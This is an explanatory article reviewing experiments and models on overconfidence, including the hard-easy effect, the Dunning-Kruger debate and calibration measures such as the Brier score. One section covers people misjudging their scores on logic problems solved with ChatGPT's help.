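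Blavatskyy describes a controlled experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which participants went from overconfident to underconfident when the task became less familiar, and the shift was stronger when money was at stake. However, Hoelzl and Rustichini inferred confidence from votes on how to award a prize, and Protte reran the experiment and found that people had other motives for such votes. Practice in the laboratory also differs from long familiarity with a game, since Clark and Friesen's students were no more optimistic after ten rounds of a decoding task.

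What people know about their own results also seems to matter. Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, used people's choices to estimate how likely they thought they were to finish in the top half. People were overconfident on average only when they had received minimal feedback on a trial task. With more detailed feedback, the average error disappeared, but identifiable groups of overconfident and underconfident people remained. Kinnl and colleagues' participants, who never learned their share of the work, fit this pattern. Blavatskyy's students also judged their answers without being told which were right, but most of them were underconfident.

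None of these differences explains why 47 of Niederle and Vesterlund's 80 participants thought they had come first out of four, while only 7% of Urbig and colleagues' participants thought they had beaten three quarters of people, but task difficulty might. Moore and Healy found that people rank themselves too high relative to others on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, and Niederle and Vesterlund's task was adding two-digit numbers, which most people can do. But Moore and Healy also found that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks, whereas Clark and Friesen's decoders won only about a third of their early rounds and still forecast too few wins.

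## Why do people overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones?

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. When they judge their rank, they usually make the opposite errors, placing themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain both patterns by supposing that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well.

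In their account, a task counts as hard if it turns out harder than people expected, whatever the score. Clark and Friesen's decoders improved more than they expected, which made the later rounds easier than they expected, so their low forecasts fit the account. It doesn't explain why they underestimated their improvement.

### From a feeling to an estimate

Suppose someone is about to take a ten-question quiz and expects to score m. Her actual score, X, is the sum of two things she doesn't know in advance:

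X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz, which is high if the quiz is easy. L is how far her score is above or below that average, through skill or luck. She expects S to be m and L to be zero, with variances vS and vL. After the quiz she has a feeling, Y, about how it went. Y equals her score plus an error with mean zero and variance vE. Moore and Healy assume that S, L and the error are independent and normally distributed.

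Feelings about a quiz differ for three reasons: quizzes vary in difficulty, people do better or worse than average, and feelings are partly wrong. Only the first two are differences in the score itself. If her feeling, y, is higher than she expected, she should therefore credit her score with only part of the surprise, namely the score's share of the total variance:

E[X|y] = m + (y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

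Rearranging gives a weighted average of her expectation and her feeling:

E[X|y] = a × m + (1 − a) × y, where a = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

The weight a is the share of the variance that comes from error. It ranges from zero, when her feelings are exact and she should believe them, to nearly 1, when they are almost uninformative and she should stick to what she expected beforehand.

If m is 5 and the variances vS, vL and vE are 5, 3 and 2, then a is 0.2. Feelings are right on average, so people who scored 1 feel on average that they scored 1, and their average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. People who scored 9 estimate 8.2 on average. If each right answer pays 50 cents, the low scorers expect an average of 90 cents and get 50 cents, while the high scorers expect an average of $4.10 and get $4.50.

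The same feeling is also evidence about other people's scores. Another person's score depends on the same quiz difficulty, S, but not on her own luck or the error in her feeling. She should therefore adjust her estimate of that person's score by only vS / (vS + vL + vE) of the surprise, which is half in this example.

| True score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of another's score | Earnings gap at 50 cents a question |
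|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | +$0.40 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 7.0 | −$0.40 |

On a quiz so hard that the average score is 1, someone who scores 1 overestimates her score by 0.8 points but also believes she is 1.2 points behind a typical participant, when their scores are equal. She would overestimate her earnings under a piece rate and underestimate them in a tournament. On a quiz where the average score is 9, a typical participant would make the opposite mistakes.

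### How a rational person can be wrong on average

For people who scored 1, the best possible estimate of their own score is too high. The researcher knows they scored 1, while they know that the quiz felt like a 1. Scores near 5 are more common than scores near 0, so that feeling comes more often from a 2 that felt bad than from a 0 that felt good. People who feel they scored 1 actually scored 1.8 on average, so 1.8 is the right guess.

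The researcher, who knows the scores, groups everyone who scored 1 and finds that their guesses average 0.8 too high. A person's overestimates and underestimates cancel over all the quizzes she had reason to expect, but a researcher who hands out only hard quizzes sees just the overestimates. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, make this point about an earlier version of the model. By this logic, it is a mistake to judge the easy-quiz and hard-quiz groups separately.

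Moore and Healy's predictions require only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and how the task felt, not that people are perfect statisticians. This makes the account robust, but a hard-easy effect therefore cannot show whether people give their expectations the right weight or too much. To find out, researchers would need to observe how the task felt directly.

### What happened over 18 quizzes

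In Moore and Healy's experiment, 82 students took an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as history and sports. The order was random, except that each block of three rounds included one quiz of each difficulty. Before each quiz, students predicted their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They estimated both scores again right after the quiz, before seeing the answers, and earned money for accuracy each time.

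Before the quizzes, students expected an average of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person. The estimates and errors below come from their judgements straight after each quiz.

| Quiz | Average score | Estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

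Both errors went in the predicted directions. The more students overestimated their scores on a quiz, the more they tended to underplace themselves on it, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 18 quizzes. At 50 cents a question, a typical student would have expected to earn 75 cents on a hard quiz and would have earned 36.

The students gave their expectations little weight when judging themselves. Other things equal, scoring one point higher raised their estimate of their own score by 0.86, while expecting one point more beforehand raised it by 0.08. They gave their expectations more weight when judging someone else, as the model predicts, and the corresponding figures were 0.31 and 0.28. In those judgments they also took account of how hard the quiz was for people in general.

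Expectations also pulled estimates more strongly on hard quizzes than on easy ones. The average estimate was about 17% of the way from the true score to the expected score of 5.36 on hard quizzes, and about 6% on easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people had better information about their performance on easy quizzes. Someone who names the capital of the United States knows that the answer is right, whereas someone who guesses the best-selling album of all time may have no idea whether the guess is right.

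Some of the overestimation on hard quizzes could arise simply because scores cannot go below zero. A student with no right answers who misjudges their score can only guess too high, and with an average of 0.71, many students must have scored at or near zero. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in tests where scores are far from both ends of the scale.

Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, ran four such experiments in Barcelona. Participants answered 20 general knowledge and logic questions for €0.25 per right answer, then guessed how many they had got right. One group chose between two answers to each question, and the other chose among five. In the first experiment, the five-option group averaged 8.36 right answers but guessed 10.76, overestimating their earnings by €0.60. The two-option group averaged 13.52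 but guessed 11.67, underestimating their earnings by €0.46.

The other three experiments had the same pattern. Average scores ranged from 6.23 to 14.38 across groups, but average guesses ranged only from 9.67 to 12.75. These participants relied on their expectations far more than Moore and Healy's students did, perhaps because multiple-choice questions make it hard to tell a lucky guess from a right answer. They also earned nothing for guessing their scores accurately.

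### Why the ranges were too narrow

The model does not explain overprecision, which Moore and Healy's students also showed. In each forecast, a student gave about 90% of the probability to a range of scores. These ranges covered about three of the 11 possible scores on average and contained the true score only 73% of the time.

That figure combines forecasts made at different stages. The worst were those students made before seeing the quiz, when their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Straight after the quiz this rose to 86%, so students were only slightly too sure once they had seen the questions. They also had some sense of how much they knew, since those with the widest ranges tended to make the biggest errors.

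In the model, a person knows how unreliable her feelings are, so her 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Moore and Healy say that their theory offers little guidance on when to expect overprecision. But the model does predict what happens if people think their feelings are more reliable than they are. In the earlier example, the error in feelings has a variance of 2. If she believes it is 0.5, the weight she gives to her expectation falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. After scoring 1, she will guess about 1.24 on average instead of 1.8, so she will overestimate herself by less. But her 90% ranges will contain the truth only about 60% of the time.

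Being too sure of oneself, or overprecision, can make estimates of one's score look more accurate on very hard and very easy tasks. Students with narrower ranges for their scores did overestimate less on hard quizzes and underestimate less on easy ones, although some of them may have known their scores better. *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention* (Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner, 2026) adds overprecision as a separate ingredient to a model of people who decide how much costly information to take in, and finds that it distorts how much they value learning more.

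### Beliefs about rank are less predictable

Grieco and Hogarth's experiments supported Moore and Healy's account for scores but less clearly for rank. To measure beliefs about rank, they offered participants six choices between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and one whose chance of winning equalled the participant's percentile in the group. A person who thought they ranked in the middle would pick the percentile gamble about three times out of six. In the first experiment, those who took the hard test picked it 3.16 times on average, and those who took the easy test picked it 2.63 times. Neither figure differs significantly from 3, and the account implies the opposite order.

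The researchers concluded that the account explains estimates of scores but not of rank. However, the two groups' guesses of their own scores differed by less than one point, so neither had much reason to think it had done unusually well or badly. When participants learned their actual scores and chose again, the hard-test group picked the percentile gamble 1.72 times and the easy-test group 3.78 times. This is the pattern Moore and Healy describe, because people who learned they had done badly were too quick to infer that others had done better.

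The format of the question mattered at least as much. In the fourth experiment, participants ranked four options, including a sure payment of €0.75, instead of choosing between two. Before learning their scores, both groups avoided the percentile gamble, preferring it to the 50% gamble only 1.20 and 1.59 times out of six on average. Yet 73% of them said they were about as good as other people at the quiz.

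### Most people can have good reason to think they are above average

Moore and Healy's explanation of why people misjudge their rank depends on people being unsure how hard the task is. Benoît and Dubra show that even when people know exactly how hard it is, most of them can rate themselves above average without making a mistake.

In their example, a third of drivers are bad, a third are middling and a third are good, and their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero respectively. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are. Out of 300 drivers, 20 bad, 60 middling and 100 good ones get through the period without an accident. Each of these 180 now has a chance of 100 in 180, or about 56%, of being in the best third, so 60% of all drivers can reasonably say that they are better than the median driver.

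The beliefs still add up correctly. The other 120 drivers, who did have accidents, know they are not in the best third and think they are twice as likely to be bad as middling. If a task is so hard that most people fail, the same reasoning makes most of them rate themselves below average. A survey that only counts how many people rate themselves above average does not measure how strongly each of them believes it. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) concludes that such counts alone cannot show overconfidence.

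The argument applies to the 47 people in Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament who guessed that they had come first out of four. Only an exactly right guess earned money, so it made sense to guess first if that seemed the most likely of the four places, even if its probability was only a little over 25%. There were about 20 first places, so all 47 guesses could have been reasonable if these people put their chances of coming first, on average, at no more than 20 in 47, or about 43%.

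Only 30% of people can be in the top 30%, which limits how many can reasonably believe they are. If a share x of a population each reasonably believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top share y, then x × q cannot be larger than y. For example, at most 60% of people can reasonably think they have an even chance or better of being in the top 30%. In a well-known survey from 1981, 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the top 30% for skill. That exceeds the limit if each of them meant they had at least an even chance of belonging there, though the survey paid nothing for accurate answers.

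### Tests that people fail

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, used limits like these to test people who had money at stake. In their first experiment, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy quiz of maths and logic puzzles. Before taking the quiz, they chose between a 50% chance of winning $10 and a bet that paid $10 if they finished in the top 30%. About 52% bet on themselves, which is within the limit of 60%. But reasonable people who make that bet should win it at least half the time, and only 33% of those who bet on themselves won.

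In the second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Their answers averaged 67%. Reasonable beliefs would have averaged 50%, or just under 52% given how the experiment rounded answers.

Moore and Healy's account could explain some overplacement here if the quizzes were easier than people expected. However, half of the participants in the first experiment had seen a chart of other people's scores on the quiz, which should have removed most of their doubt about its difficulty, and they bet no differently from the rest. Wanting to look clever does not seem to explain the overplacement either. Telling some participants that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligence goes with higher pay and better health, lowered their scores but did not change their bets.

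A preference for control, which also influenced some of Protte's voters, explains more of the overrating. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that this preference led people to overstate their beliefs about themselves by 18% under a payment rule like the one in the second experiment. If the students did the same, their true average belief was about 57%, which is still too high but by less than half as much.

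Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked people how likely they were to hold each position in the population, and also found that rational use of information could not account for the results. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, rejected the rational explanation using 1,016 people's judgements of how they ranked on two cognitive tests. However, Benoît and colleagues count the experiments by Clark and Friesen and by Moore and Healy as proper tests that found no general overplacement. It seems that people can have good reasons to rate themselves too highly, but on easy tests they often do so by more than those reasons justify.

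### A stable bias or a changing one?

Moore and Healy's students overrated themselves on hard quizzes and underrated themselves on easy ones within the same session. This suggests that overconfidence is not simply a trait, because a trait would make confident people overrate themselves on both. Moore and Healy also found no significant correlation between any of the three kinds of overconfidence and gender, personality, narcissism or cognitive ability, though with 82 students they could easily have missed a modest one.

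Personality did strongly affect how people ranked themselves in Burks and colleagues' much larger sample, in a pattern the researchers attribute to a wish to impress others. The two findings are compatible, since the difficulty of a task could determine whether most people overrate or underrate themselves, while personality makes some of them err further.

*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* uses an anagram game designed to compare a fixed bias with the effects of experience. The 410 players could stop with their winnings after the first or second of the three levels. They put their chance of passing the easy first level at 77% on average, and 87% of them passed. Before starting, the 207 players who had no choice of route put their chance of passing the second level at about 60%. Only 51 of them (25%) passed it, although some had chosen to stop before trying it. The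 same players were therefore underconfident about the first level and overconfident about the second, as Moore and Healy's account implies.

The researchers also attribute the movement of confidence towards the middle to imagination. Someone who is almost sure to succeed can still imagine failing, and someone who is almost sure to fail can imagine succeeding. In their model, people treat the imagined outcome as evidence, so even those who judge their ability correctly become too cautious about easy tasks and too hopeful about hard ones. The imagined evidence also makes people surer of their estimates, which produces overprecision. However, the experiment did not observe what players imagined or pay them for accurate forecasts.

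The players also failed to account for how strongly passing one level predicted passing the next. For about half of the 207 players, the second and third levels were equally hard, each requiring 20 anagrams out of 30, so anyone able to pass the second would very probably pass the third. Yet just before the second level, these players' average confidence in passing the third was about 70% of their confidence in passing the second, the same ratio as among players whose third level was much harder. They did recognise the link when deciding whether to go on, as 21 of the 22 who passed the second level chose to attempt the third.

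## Do the worst performers know least about how they did?

On most tests, the people with the lowest scores overestimate their scores the most. Kruger and Dunning described this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argued that people often need the same skills to do a task well as to judge how well they did it. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and not notice the errors.

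Most researchers accept the pattern, but many dispute the explanation. The pattern could appear even if good and bad performers knew themselves equally well.

### Two logic tests at Cornell

In one of Kruger and Dunning's four studies, 45 psychology students at Cornell University took a 20-question logic test for course credit and then estimated their scores. Their average estimate of 13.3 was close to their average score of 12.9, but the bottom quarter averaged 9.6 and thought they had 14.2, while the top quarter averaged 16.9 and thought they had 14.0. Had the test paid 50 cents per correct answer, the bottom quarter would have expected $7.10 on average and earned $4.80, and the top quarter would have expected $7.00 and earned $8.45.

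The best and worst students gave almost the same estimate. On average, the bottom quarter guessed 4.6 too high and the top quarter 2.9 too low. If every student had guessed 14, those errors would have been 4.4 and 2.9. The top quarter came closer to the truth, but nothing in their estimates suggests they had noticed how well they did.

The errors look larger when students judged their rank. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Much of this gap comes from the scale. As Scientific American explains, the bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition, so a student at that level who claimed to be average would overestimate their rank by 38 points.

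Kruger and Dunning's best evidence comes from an experiment in which they taught people a skill after testing them on it. They gave 140 students ten versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and a rule and must work out which cards to turn over to check the rule. The bottom quarter got 0.3 right on average and thought they had got 5.5 right. Half of the students then had a ten-minute lesson in the logic, while the others did something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone reviewed their own answers, marked the ones they thought were right, and estimated their scores again.

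Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson lowered their average estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students also judged correctly whether their answers were right or wrong on 9.3 of the ten questions, against 3.5 for the untrained. These results show that knowing how to solve a problem helps people see their mistakes on it. It is less clear that failing to see mistakes explains why low scorers misjudge their results on ordinary tests, where they get many questions right and know that they are guessing on others.

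### How luck creates the same pattern

Suppose nine people take a 20-question test. Three have the skill to get 8 right on average, three can get 10 and three can get 12. In each trio, one person has bad luck and loses two points, one has good luck and gains two, and one scores their average. All nine know their own skill but can't tell how lucky they were, so they estimate 8, 10 or 12.

| Score | People with that score | Average estimate | Average error | Error if everyone adds 2 to their estimate |
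|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 8 | +2 | +4 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | +1 | +3 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | +2 |
| 12 | 2 | 11 | −1 | +1 |
| 14 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 0 |

All nine people have the same self-knowledge, yet the lowest scorer overestimates by 2 points and the highest scorer underestimates by 2. The person who scored 6 came last partly because of bad luck she didn't know about. This is an example of regression to the mean. People selected for extreme scores tend to have had unusually good or bad luck, which their estimates don't reflect.

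Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom about equal, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. But regression can also produce unequal errors if everyone is a little too optimistic. In the last column of the table, which assumes this, the lowest scorer's estimate is 4 points too high, or $2 at 50 cents a question, and the highest scorer's is exactly right.

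Researchers can remove the effect of luck by sorting people on one test and measuring their errors on another. The woman who scored 6 would average 8 on further tests, so her estimate of 8 would be right. But a second test does not help if the estimates are vague. People who have little idea how they did tend to make a general guess, which is sensible in Moore and Healy's model. If that guess is 14, people who score 9 will overestimate and people who score 17 will underestimate on every test, even if they are all equally unsure of their scores.

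### Testing the explanation

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, responded to these criticisms in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008). They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their scores straight after a real exam marked out of 40. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 on average and thought they had scored 30.4. The top quarter scored 34.8 and thought they had scored 32.9.

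To correct for luck, the researchers used the students' scores on a second exam five weeks later. The correlation between the two exams was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The correction divides the slope, which is how much a student's estimate rises for each extra point scored, by this correlation. The averages for the top and bottom quarters imply a slope of about 0.2, which the correction raises to about 0.4. If students knew their scores, the slope would be 1.

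The correction reduced low scorers' overestimation only from 8.4 points to 7.2, while top scorers' underestimation fell from 1.7 points to 0.2. Luck in the exam therefore can't explain most of the low scorers' error. But the correction deals only with noise in the scores, so it doesn't show whether low scorers had less insight or everyone made vague and optimistic guesses.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also describe a challenge from Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), who gave people tasks that seemed either easy or difficult. People of all abilities ranked themselves high after an easy task and low after a difficult one. The worst performers were therefore far too confident on easy tasks but quite accurate on difficult ones, where the best performers were the furthest off. This reversal would not be expected if poor performers lacked insight into how they did.

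Ehrlinger and colleagues argued that people know real tasks better than laboratory trivia quizzes. At a university debating tournament where speakers did not learn any results until the end of six rounds, the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their matches but had actually won 22%. The top quarter were also too optimistic. They thought they had won 95% but had won 77%.

In three further studies, Ehrlinger and colleagues offered incentives for accurate estimates, and the bottom quarter still overestimated how well they did. This suggests that low scorers aren't just unwilling to admit that they did badly.

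| Study with incentives | Bottom quarter's score | Their estimate | Top quarter's score | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | 7.0% | 37.5% | 83.7% | 73.3% |
| Study 4 | 41.3% | 60.0% | 74.4% | 71.7% |
| Study 5 | 50.0% | 66.4% | 91.3% | 75.0% |

These results make it unlikely that low scorers were just pretending. They don't test the regression explanation, though, because an incentive to be accurate does not make a vague impression clearer. Pride may still play a part. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) changed how relevant a task seemed to people after they had finished it. Low performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant, and the change came too late to affect anyone's skill.

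The economists Krajc and Ortmann (2008) proposed another explanation in *Are the unskilled really that unaware?*, arguing that low performers find it harder to judge their rank because many of them have similar levels of skill. Schlösser, Dunning, Johnson and Kruger (2013) tested this explanation in *How unaware are the unskilled?* and found little support for it.

Two later studies seem to conflict. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) simulated people whose self-estimates contained only noise and a general tendency to feel above average, and the results looked much like real data. They also found that among 929 adults, self-estimates of intelligence were about as scattered for less able people as for more able ones. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) collected much larger samples, including 3,543 people who took a 20-question logic test. They found that a model in which low scorers are worse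 at telling whether an answer is right fitted the data better than one in which everyone is equally good at it.

Both groups could be right, because low scorers might have less insight but overestimate themselves for some other reason. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, designed an experiment to separate the two claims. They measured the skill of 151 current and former students on 48 puzzles, each of which involved choosing which of two shapes completed a pattern. The students then did 90 more puzzles, rated their confidence after each one, and estimated their overall performance at the end. Measuring skill on separate puzzles removed the effect of luck, but less skilled students still overestimated their performance more (the correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.43).

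The researchers used the confidence ratings to measure insight directly. They calculated d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells right solutions from wrong ones. They then calculated meta-d′, the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the share of the information behind a person's choices that was also reflected in their confidence ratings.

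Less skilled students had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was not reliably correlated with skill (r = −0.13). Poor solvers had less information about the puzzles but used it about as well as good solvers did. They were also less confident.

McIntosh and colleagues modelled why the worst performers overestimated themselves, and found that the pattern came almost entirely from the scores, which vary more than people's estimates do. The worst performers did have weaker insight, but differences in insight slightly reduced the pattern. Students in this experiment underestimated themselves on average, and the best solvers' errors were larger than the worst solvers'.

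Low scorers do usually overestimate how they did, and the evidence supports a weaker version of Kruger and Dunning's claim, that people who know less are worse at spotting their own mistakes. It does not support the stronger claim that this is why low scorers usually overestimate. McIntosh and colleagues allow for exceptions when people confidently follow a wrong rule. The card puzzles may be one, since students who got almost none right thought they had solved more than half. In paid experiments generally, a large gap between perceived and realised earnings among the lowest earners is weak evidence that they have less insight than others.

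### Typing for a target

People are less likely to mistake a wrong answer for a right one when typing than when answering logic questions. Nakamoto and Mori (2025), in *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, asked 128 students at Kansai University in Japan to copy up to 75 12-digit numbers in five minutes. Each student chose a target beforehand and received 1,000 yen for attending. Students who reached their target earned another 20 yen for each number in it, with nothing extra for exceeding it, and those who missed it earned only the attendance fee.

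Under this rule, a sensible target is lower than the score a person expects. Suppose a student expects 26 correct numbers, with a standard deviation of 3. Her best target is 22, which she would reach about 93% of the time. It would earn her about 411 yen on average, compared with about 294 yen for a target of 26 and about 73 yen for a target of 30.

Nakamoto and Mori varied what students learned before they chose.

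| What students saw first | Students | Average target | Average score | Reached their target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 23% |
| Their own score in a practice round | 34 | 24.9 | 28.0 | 76% |
| The scores of 30 other students | 30 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 70% |
| Both | 33 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 88% |

Students who saw nothing set their targets far too high. To reach the average target, they needed to copy a number every 7.4 seconds, but they took 11.6 seconds. That target was worth about 810 yen, but 77% of the students missed their own target and earned nothing from the task.

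Both good and poor typists set unrealistic targets, so Nakamoto and Mori concluded that the Dunning-Kruger pattern was absent. This is a weak test, because the study had only 31 students with fairly similar scores and no separate measure of skill.

Students who saw only other people's scores learned nothing about their own typing, yet their average target was 16 numbers lower than that of students who saw nothing. The two groups scored nearly the same, at 26.5 and 25.8. This suggests that the students had misjudged how long the task takes, not how they compared with other typists. It fits Moore and Healy's view that people often misjudge their performance because they misjudge the task.

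However, a target is an imperfect measure of belief. Some students may have treated it as something to strive for, or not realised that they could lose everything by setting it too high. Students who saw other people's scores may also have used them to choose a target without changing what they believed about themselves. Nakamoto and Mori also assigned whole sessions of about 15 students to each condition. With only about two sessions per condition, anything unusual about one session could have affected the results.

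### Estimating a score achieved with AI help

People who use an AI assistant have to judge the assistant's answers as well as their own. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people in the United States the same 20 logic problems that Jansen and colleagues had used. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message each time. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved using the AI.

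The researchers ran two studies and promised a bonus for estimates close to the true score only in the second. They paid everyone the full £0.50 regardless of accuracy. The second study also included people who worked without AI.

| Group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, no promised bonus | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| With AI, promised bonus | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
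| Without AI, promised bonus | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |

People in the second study still overestimated their scores when promised a bonus, but everyone was promised one, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so people overestimated by about the same amount with and without AI.

When participants used AI, much of their error in judging their own scores seems to have come from misjudging the assistant. In the first study, they thought ChatGPT would have solved almost 18 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. About 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by copying in the question and accepting the answer. People who do this are estimating the assistant's score when they estimate their own. If the assistant had solved nearly every problem, an estimate of 17 would have been too low.

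In the raw numbers, low scorers overestimated their scores more than high scorers did, as is usual. In the first study, the 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and thought they had 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers all got 16 and thought they had 17.7. In the second study, the difference appeared both with and without AI, and was larger without it.

Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, because they defined the effect through a statistical model. Let θ stand for a person's skill and Φ for the function that turns it into a probability of answering correctly. The model then has:

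actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

b is a bias shared by the whole group. If σ is 1, b raises everyone's estimate by the same amount of skill. If σ is greater than 1, estimates move towards the middle, so low scorers guess too high and high scorers guess too low. Fernandes and colleagues count the effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ above 1. In the first study they estimated b at 0.45 and σ at 1.01 for people with AI. For Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, the figures were 0.23 and 1.78. The estimates below follow from those values.

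| Expected score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Even with AI, people who expect to score 16 overestimate by less than those who expect to score 10, partly because a score can't go above 20. The raw difference can therefore remain when the effect disappears in the model. σ is the same for everyone in a group, so a high value means that estimates bunch towards the middle, not that low scorers know less about how they did. The second study gave similar but less clear-cut results, with σ at 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without.

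Scores with AI were also too similar for "low" and "high" to mean much. In the first study nobody scored above 16, and 114 of the 246 participants scored 14 or 15. Most people used the same assistant, so a difference of a point or two may mostly reflect when they happened to overrule it.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2 in both studies. Participants also had little sense of which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people using AI in the second study rated their confidence at 86 on average when right and 83 when wrong. Without AI, the ratings were 78 and 73.

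## How well does confidence in an answer track whether it is right?

People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but often only slightly. The people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT were too sure of their answers overall, and almost as sure of the wrong ones as of the right ones. Researchers measure general overconfidence separately from the failure to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a person can have either fault without the other.

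### Scoring ten answers

The simplest measure of overconfidence is a person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. Sort a person's n answers by stated confidence. Let n_k be the number of answers with confidence p_k, and let f_k be the share of those answers that are right. If p̄ is the average confidence and f̄ is the share right overall, then:

p̄ − f̄ = (1/n) × Σ n_k × (p_k − f_k)

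Errors in opposite directions cancel when they are averaged. Suppose a woman is 60% confident in half her answers and gets 70% of them right, and is 90% confident in the other half and gets 80% of them right. Her average error is zero, though her confidence is off by 10 points in each half.

The Brier score squares each error, so nothing cancels. For a single answer it is (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version in the bonus study added the squared errors on both options, which makes it exactly twice as large. Work on forecasting by Murphy in the 1970s and Yates in the 1980s split the average score into parts:

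average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/n) × Σ n_k × (p_k − f_k)²

resolution = (1/n) × Σ n_k × (f_k − f̄)²

uncertainty = f̄ × (1 − f̄)

Lower scores are better. Calibration error is zero when each confidence level equals the share of answers given at that level that are right. Resolution is high when some confidence levels contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and is greatest when that share is half.

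Suppose Maya and Leo each answer ten two-option questions and get six right. Maya rates every answer at 60%. Leo rates his six right answers at 90% and his four wrong ones at 80%. His calibration error is [6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.8 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.262, and his resolution is [6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 4 × (0 − 0.6)²] / 10 = 0.24.

| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus share right | 0 | +26 points |
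| Calibration error | 0 | 0.262 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Under the bonus study's rule for yes/no questions, Maya would earn $19.00 for her ten answers and Leo $18.45. But Leo was wrong on every answer he rated at 80% and right on all the others, so anyone who noticed this pattern could get all ten right by reversing his 80% answers.

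Resolution also matters when people take advice, because they need to know when to trust themselves. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from artificial advisers. They fell well short of the best possible use of the advice, and the size of the shortfall varied with their own calibration and resolution.

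### How often people are right when they feel sure

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 two-option questions each. Three hundred asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and the other 50 were general knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%.

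Across nearly 28,000 ratings, the students were right on 56% of the answers they rated at 50%, 70% of those they rated between 71% and 80%, and 89% of those they rated at 100%. Accuracy therefore rose with confidence, but by 33 percentage points across the scale instead of the 50 that perfect calibration would produce. Because these figures pool all the students, some of the rise may come from students who knew more also being more confident.

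Students' confidence tracked their accuracy less closely on general knowledge questions than on city questions. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were right 91% of the time on the city questions but only 72% of the time on general knowledge.

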